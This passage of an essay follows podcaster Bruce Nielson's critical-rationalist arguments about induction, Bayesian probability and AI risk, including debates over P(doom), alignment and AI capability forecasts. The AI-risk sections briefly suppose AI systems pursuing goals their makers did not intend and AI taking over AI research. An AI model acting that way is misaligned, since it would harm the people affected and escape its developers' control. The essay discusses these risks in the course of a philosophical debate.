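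The reply is more convincing when h is a prediction. If the prior treats every proportion of black ravens as equally likely, seeing one black raven raises the probability that the next is black from 1/2 to 2/3. Popper and Miller's split gives +1/3 for "the next is black or the first was" and −1/6 for "the next is black or the first was not". Both figures are right, but the probability of a prediction entirely about an unseen raven still went up. The proof therefore doesn't show that Bayesian learning from experience is impossible. The rise depends on the prior, though, and some priors would have prevented it.

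### Mitchell's argument about bias-free learning

In August 2024, Nielson reached this point by another route, the argument for the "futility of bias-free learning" in computer scientist Tom Mitchell's well-known machine learning textbook. Suppose a learner must predict the colours of three ravens, each black or white, and rules out none of the eight possible combinations in advance. After two black ravens, two combinations remain, one in which the third raven is black and one in which it is white. However many ravens the learner sees, exactly half of the remaining combinations make the next one black. A Bayesian who gives every combination the same prior will therefore always put the probability that the next raven is black at 1/2.

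The learner can generalise only by favouring some combinations beforehand, and this preference cannot come from the observations. Mitchell calls it a bias, without implying that it is a fault.

In episode 91, Nielson argued that this is Popper's argument against induction in different words. Mitchell calls what a biased learner does "induction", whereas Popper used the word only for something that would need no bias. Machine learning is then a kind of induction, but not the kind that Popper refuted. Nielson was "shocked" that critical rationalists were not citing Mitchell constantly, and wondered whether anyone else wanted to apply Popper to machine learning in this way.

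The comparison, like Popper's story of the machine and the coloured balls, explains more than the 2021 paper's two definitions of induction, because Mitchell identifies what a learning machine needs besides data. But his argument doesn't favour Popper over the Bayesians, who can accept every step and say that the prior is the bias.

Norton also denies that there is a universal formal rule of induction. He argues that particular facts make particular inductions reasonable. A chemist can infer an element's melting point from one sample, because samples of a pure element melt at the same temperature, but should not do the same with wax. Popper would call the assumption about elements a conjecture, a Bayesian would give it a probability, and Norton would say that earlier evidence supports it. All three agree that observations alone are not enough, but they disagree about the status of the assumptions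 a reasoner adds.

### The exchange with Kieren

In a long conversation with Nielson, a philosopher named Kieren argued for inductivism and claimed that critical rationalism depends on induction. Nielson replied in episode 128, *Induction's Immunizing Strategy*, with what he and Johansen call a "striking counter-claim". He said Kieren had broken the ratchet by stripping his theory of induction of all substantive content and turning it into a concept, which nobody can falsify.

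The complaint is fair if "induction" means any use of past experience. Popper's method would then be inductive by definition, as would every other way of learning, so the claim would rule nothing out. Masrani had made a similar complaint about the five steps in Nielson's own paper, which seemed to fit any algorithm.

The engineer's problem remains, whatever anyone calls it. Suppose a rival to the tested bridge formula says that the formula will hold until midnight and then fail. Both have passed the same tests, and the rival is just as easy to test tomorrow. A critical rationalist will reject the rival because it raises a new problem (why midnight?) and solves none. That seems right, but it means preferring some theories to others before the tests that could separate them, which is a bias in Mitchell's sense. Kieren therefore has a point if he means that Popperians also need assumptions that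 the evidence does not supply, but it doesn't follow that they need a rule for turning observations into probable theories.

The same episode covers whether Popper lacked a notion of support, as Kieren argued, and whether he rejected every form of justification. On support, at least, Popper's work counts against Kieren. Popper proposed a formula that calculates degrees of corroboration from probabilities, but he insisted that the result was not itself a probability.

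### Chances, estimates and theories

Nielson accepts some uses of probability that Deutsch rejects. In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, Deutsch (2016) wants to remove probability from both scientific method, where Bayesians use it for degrees of belief, and fundamental physics. Nielson shares Deutsch's doubts about the Bayesians but has questioned the claim about physics in several episodes.

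That claim concerns the chances of repeatable events, such as a 1/6 chance that a die lands on six. In the many-worlds version of quantum theory, which Deutsch defends, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. The laws governing all the branches together are deterministic, so nothing is fundamentally random. Deutsch concludes that probability is like the theory that the Earth is flat, which is false but good enough for laying out a garden.

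In episode 134, *The Deutsch Slot Machine*, Nielson went through the mathematics of this argument and could not get it to work. He concluded that Deutsch's reasoning seems to imply that probability is not comparable to a flat-earth approximation, and asked anyone who understood the argument to show him his mistake. He also considered whether the dispute was only about definitions.

Deutsch's remarks elsewhere suggest one weakness in the analogy. Someone who plans a long enough journey on a flat map will end up in the wrong place. But Deutsch told the economist Tyler Cowen, on Conversations with Tyler, that a decision theory with randomness leads to the same rational decisions as one based on many worlds. If so, a gambler never makes a worse decision because he believes in chance, and "approximation" is an odd word for the theory he uses. Chance may still not be fundamental, since two theories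 can lead to the same decisions and describe different worlds.

Nielson thus rejects a leading argument against chances, but rejecting it does not amount to a theory of what chances are. Popper thought they were real physical tendencies, which he called "propensities". He also had to explain how anyone could test them, because a 1/6 chance of rolling a six does not strictly rule out a hundred sixes in a row. He proposed that scientists agree to treat sufficiently improbable results as refutations.

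Nielson's acceptance of statistical estimates is easier to document. In a 2021 paper, he and Elton accepted statistical induction and based it on frequentism, which treats probabilities as long-run frequencies. Masrani also finds such estimates useful. A hospital can estimate how many nurses it will need next December by assuming that the month will resemble previous Decembers, even though that assumption is not strictly true.

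Bayesian methods can produce such estimates without Bayesian epistemology. In *Gathering of philosophers and physicists unaware of modern reconciliation of Bayes* (2015), Gelman replied "Noooooooooo!" to a report that Bayesian confirmation theory had replaced Popper's falsificationism. Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue that the most successful kinds of Bayesian statistics do not support the inductive philosophy that usually accompanies them. A statistician can use Bayes' theorem to estimate a model's unknown quantities, then test the model in a more Popperian way, by checking whether data simulated from it look like the real data. If they don't, the statistician can replace the model.

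Nielson does not accept assigning a probability to an explanatory theory such as general relativity. The evidence is his 2021 case against Solomonoff induction and his refusal to follow Phillips in 2024. Deutsch argues for the same conclusion. Quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are exactly true is zero, and it is certain that at least one is false. Yet physicists learn far more from the two theories than from that fact. A Bayesian can reply that both may be *approximately* true with high probability. This avoids the contradiction, but the probability has no meaning until someone defines "approximately true".

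Someone can reject such numbers and still accept that evidence supports theories. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, Norton argues that a great mass of evidence supports the conservation of energy very strongly, even if it is futile to put a probability on how strongly. Norton considers this support inductive, which Nielson would presumably dispute, but a critical rationalist who doesn't object to talk of support could accept the rest.

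## 2022 to 2026: AI risk, P(doom) and forecasts

Nielson discussed the dangers of AI before most of his arguments with Bayesians. In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, he devoted episode 49 of The Theory of Anything to whether Elon Musk was right that AGI research is like "summoning the demon" and needs regulation.

### Genes and alignment

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. Nielson came to the topic through genetics. Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning they can come to understand anything that can be understood, and some of Deutsch's fans had concluded that genes play no part in personality. Nielson thought this went too far. In the two episodes before the one on alignment, he listed ways genes could influence a universal explainer without determining its ideas, such as by directing attention or using pleasure and pain as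 incentives.

In Episode 49, Nielson treats the way genes keep a general intelligence roughly in line with their interests as an alignment programme that already exists. He asks what stops people from doing the same to an AGI, and whether they should even if they can. The second question is a serious worry for a follower of Deutsch, because in Deutsch's view an AGI would be a person, and the previous episode was about how genes "coerce" us.

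Nielson took alignment to be a real problem with a possible solution, which many critical rationalists would not grant. But the precedent isn't very reassuring, since genes gave people sexual desire and people then invented contraception. Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from the same history, that a process can select hard for one goal and still produce minds that pursue others. Nielson's hardest case was psychopathy, which seems to be extremely heritable in some children. He raised it as a problem for universality, but it is also a problem for alignment, since it suggests that a mind can be intelligent and lack the usual restraints.

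### The reply to Patel

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel opened an interview with Deutsch by asking whether AIs will be smarter than humans. Nielson spent three episodes in February and March 2023 on Patel's article "Contra David Deutsch on AI", which he read as mainly a defence of IQ research. Patel cited experiments in which some people gained knowledge faster than others, and favoured a "Hardware+Scaling" hypothesis, roughly that intelligence depends on the size and quality of the machinery. If that is right, a bigger machine could be more intelligent than any human.

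Nielson compared this with a tweet by Brett Hall, another popular interpreter of Deutsch. Hall held that all people have an equal capacity to learn and differ only in how much they care about the knowledge society happens to value. Nielson criticised both men, but he credited Patel with admitting that the scaling hypothesis had problems, and he put Hall's theory in its strongest form before asking whether universality implies it.

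Patel's experiments probably would not refute Deutsch. An old laptop and a modern data centre can run the same programs, given enough memory and time, but the laptop may need a century for what the data centre does in a minute. Universality in this sense concerns what a mind can eventually understand, not how soon, so two universal explainers could differ enormously in speed.

Critical rationalists sometimes cite universality as a reason to worry less about AI, because if people can understand anything, no AI can have thoughts that are permanently beyond them. Even if that is true, an AGI could be dangerous by having ordinary thoughts a thousand times faster than anyone could check them, or by running as a million copies.

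### Language models and obedience

By May 2025 Nielson sounded less sure than in 2018 that deep learning was the wrong path to AGI. Nielson and Johansen introduced episode 108, with guest Dan Gish, by asking whether it "really, truly" makes sense to deny that the work of OpenAI or DeepMind is at least an important stepping stone towards human-level creativity. This is compatible with his earlier position, since a technique can contribute to AGI without being enough on its own, but the emphasis had changed.

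In the same episode, Nielson discussed a common argument among CritRats that today's AI is the opposite of human intelligence because it obeys and people disobey. He asked what this means, and that November he criticised the "disobedience criteria" directly. Disobedience is a poor test for a mind, because a jammed printer also fails to do what it is told, and a soldier who follows every order still has a mind.

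The argument is worse as a claim about safety. An AI that did whatever its makers wanted would be dangerous only if the wrong people controlled it, but engineers train a network to score well on some measure, which may not capture what they wanted. A system could obey its training perfectly and still do something terrible. Whether it chose its own goals, as a person can, would make little difference to the people it harmed.

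### "The Rational Doomers"

Nielson's most direct treatment of AI doom is episode 139, *The Rational Doomers*, which came about when he and Johansen got onto the subject while recording something else in spring 2026. In the episode description, they ask why the expectation of an imminent AI apocalypse has become so popular "amongst those who consider themselves the most rational kinds of people", and what assumptions lie behind it. They call it a "pessimistic assertion", so they presumably don't share it. They don't answer these questions in the description, and there seems to be no published transcript. Nielson also doesn't seem to have published a P(doom) of his own, or any written argument about whether people should have one.

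Part of the answer to the first question is historical. Liron Shapira, a software entrepreneur who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, puts his P(doom) at 50%. He found Yudkowsky's writing in college, before LessWrong had its present name. In a conversation with other rationalist podcasters, Shapira recalled that the lessons in rationality came with a "payload", the message that AI was going to kill everybody, which was why being rational mattered so much. Another podcaster in the conversation had discovered rationalism in much the same way. People who learned to reason from Yudkowsky thus also encountered the case for doom in his writing, which would explain the overlap whether or not the case is any good.

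In *AI and Philosophy of Science* (2025), Hall objects that forecasters simply assume AI will create knowledge by some version of "Bayesian reasoning". Hall finds this mistake throughout "AI 2027", a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Elton similarly complained that AI safety treats every intelligent system as an approximation of AIXI.

This is a fair criticism of some of the theory, but it weakens the forecast less. The companies in such a scenario train a system and see what it can do, and the system can work even if nobody holds the correct theory of knowledge. A Popperian who wants to rule out the danger needs the stronger claim that machines built this way will never be capable enough to threaten anyone. Nielson's questions in episode 108 suggest he would not make that claim with much confidence.

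Another possible target is pessimism. In June 2023 Nielson had hosted a long round table on Deutsch's "principle of optimism", which holds that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge. One of the topics was why pessimism attracts so many people. But someone could accept the principle and still be as frightened as Shapira, because even if enough knowledge would prevent an AI catastrophe, people might not get that knowledge in time.

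### The case against the number

The fullest Popperian argument against P(doom) itself comes from Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast Increments and debated Shapira on Doom Debates in 2024. Chugg was then doing a doctorate in statistics and machine learning, and Masrani had worked in a Bayesian machine learning lab, so neither objected to probability in general.

Shapira asks every guest for a P(doom). Chugg declined to give one, saying that any number would be a gut hunch that varied wildly from day to day and that he would not defend it or bet on it. Masrani was worried about autonomous weapons and face recognition, but put superintelligent AI killing everyone in the same category as the Rapture. Shapira then asked whether the chance of human extinction from any cause in the next hundred years was higher than one in a million. Masrani answered that "numbers are meaningless," though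 he later softened this to *almost* meaningless.

Their reason was clearest when Shapira brought up asteroids. Chugg accepted a numerical estimate there because astronomers have counts of asteroids and a physical explanation of how they move. There is nothing comparable for nuclear war or AI. For example, we have no data on how many civilisations survived building superintelligence. Chugg objected that a P(doom) puts a guess in the same format as the asteroid estimate, and people then compare the two or calculate with them as though they were the same kind of thing.

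They also argued that probability suits the future badly because the future is so unpredictable. Popper had argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge. Nobody can predict by scientific means what people will discover, since anyone who could do so would already have discovered it. Deutsch turned this into a distinction between predictions, which follow from good explanations, and prophecies, which claim to know what nobody can know yet. Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, introduced an interview with Deutsch by asking what separates the two. Popperians regard a P(doom) as a prophecy, even though it is expressed as a percentage.

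The argument about asteroids is much stronger than the other one. Popper's argument shows that nobody can know the *content* of future discoveries, but people can often predict something about their effects. A government that hires ten thousand codebreakers can reasonably expect to read more of its enemy's mail, without knowing how they will break the codes. Popper's argument counts equally against optimistic prophecies. Shapira asked whether humanity was standing on a solid bridge or a rickety one, and Masrani answered that he didn't think it was going to collapse. If future knowledge makes the next century unpredictable, it is hard to see how he could justify that prediction.

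Nielson agrees with part of this. He accepts statistical estimates, such as those for asteroids, but rejects probabilities for explanatory theories. A P(doom) is a probability for a single event, but it depends on unsettled theories about how minds and machines work, such as whether scaling is enough and whether an AGI would share human values. Judging from what Nielson has said about other things, someone with his views would have trouble giving those theories probabilities, and so would have trouble calculating a P(doom) from them. He is more willing than Masrani and Chugg to say that evidence supports a theory, so he could say that some piece of evidence supports the case for danger without saying by how much.

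### Deciding without a number

Shapira's best moment in the debate came when he raised the Cuban missile crisis. He asked whether Masrani would still have called the bridge solid on the worst evening of October 1962, and Masrani replied, "Not in that circumstance, no." Chugg was worried about American involvement in conflicts that "increase the likelihood of nuclear war". Both were therefore willing to say that catastrophe is more likely at some times than at others.

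A Bayesian can estimate someone's probability by offering them a choice between two free tickets. One pays $100 if a nuclear weapon is used in war in the next ten years, and the other pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 1,000 is the single red one. Most people would take the first. With ten red balls, or a hundred, they would start to hesitate, and the point where they switch is roughly their probability. A Popperian can refuse to choose or, as Chugg did, say that the switching point would be different tomorrow. But calling the number vague and unstable is a less serious complaint than calling it meaningless.

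In December 2024, when Nielson and Johansen interviewed Deutsch for their hundredth episode, Nielson asked whether wearing a mask had been rational during the COVID pandemic. He wanted to know how a critical rationalist should decide when there is too little data for severe tests and people have to choose anyway. The question applies even more strongly to AI, where there is less data and more at stake.

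If catching COVID is 500 times as bad as wearing a mask on a train, the mask is worth wearing when it lowers the chance of infection by more than 1 in 500. Nobody has to know whether the real reduction is 1% or 3%, because both are well over that threshold. Someone who says that the chance has no meaning at all cannot use the threshold, but still has to decide whether to wear the mask, and refusing to give a number doesn't make going without a mask any safer.

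The Popperian alternative is to compare policies by criticising them. Masrani acknowledged in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* that Mauricio, who debated the subject with him in a series of letters, pressed him on what options there are besides decision theory. One option is in Popper's political writing, which favours small reforms that people can reverse when they turn out badly. This is sensible advice for most things, but it works badly for extinction because nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

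Critical rationalists have a good objection to weighing probabilities when the stakes are this large. If extinction is a trillion times as bad as a policy's downsides, then even a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it justifies the policy. That conclusion depends almost entirely on a number somebody made up, and nobody can intuitively distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion. This is a reason to distrust arguments that combine very small probabilities with enormous stakes, but it is a much weaker reply to Shapira, who thinks the chance of extinction is one in two.

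### Keeping score

Bayesians also answer that forecasters can earn trust by being well calibrated. For example, about 10% of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. This seems to meet the demand for a series of like cases, because the forecasts form the series and the events don't have to resemble one another. Mauricio made a similar point to Masrani about "superforecasters", people with exceptionally good records, whose subjective probabilities seem to track objective ones.

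Prediction markets score forecasters by the money they win or lose. If a contract that pays a dollar when a candidate wins costs 50 cents, anyone who thinks the candidate has more than a 50% chance can buy it. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that traders who do badly lose their money and stop betting, while those who do well bet more, which makes the market more accurate over time.

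Calling the numbers meaningless gives this evidence too little weight. A person whose hundreds of forecasts about elections and wars are well calibrated must know something. But forecasts can be scored only after the questions are settled, and the settled questions mostly concern familiar events a few months or years away. Trusting the same person's P(doom) means assuming that the skill carries over to an unprecedented event that may be decades away. This is the same mistake a sixteenth-century European made in concluding that all swans are white because every swan seen so far was white. Prediction markets have the further problem that nobody who correctly bets on human extinction can collect the winnings.

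### Forecasts that can fail

Even a calibrated forecaster's P(doom) is almost impossible to test by itself. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of doom by 2050 and another gives 1%. If everyone is still alive in 2050, the first person gave that outcome a 90% probability and the second gave it 99%, so the odds shift toward the second by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Someone who started undecided between them would then favour the second by about 52% to 48%. Doom would be strong evidence for the first person's forecast, but nobody would be alive to use it.

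Complaints of this kind no longer come only from Popperians. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that AI safety has no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unites its supporters. Their critics say their work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in the matter. Their title is also a bit unfair. If doomers and optimists expect the same events until a superintelligence either turns on people or doesn't, the optimists' theory is equally untestable until then. By Popper's ratchet, both sides should commit to claims that could be proved wrong sooner.

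Forecasts of what AI can do are easier to pin down. The evaluator METR measures "time horizons", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. To illustrate with assumed figures, suppose that the best model has a time horizon of 27 hours and that horizons double every 3.6 months. A year later the horizon should be:

27 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 270 hours

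If the best model then manages only 60 hours on comparable tasks, the projection is wrong, and showing this requires no theory of probability. The projection also competes with others, such as one using the seven-month doubling time from METR's early work, which would give only about 90 hours.

Time horizons have since grown faster than the older trend of doubling every seven months, so a forecaster who relied on that trend would have underestimated the growth.

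Popper would not have been surprised that the trend broke. He insisted in *The Poverty of Historicism* that a trend is not a law. It lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, and people who extrapolate it often forget to ask what those conditions are. He was right, but his warning doesn't show that AI forecasts are exaggerated, and this one underestimated progress. Faster progress doesn't by itself make doom likely, though, because a machine could match every expert and still do as it is told.
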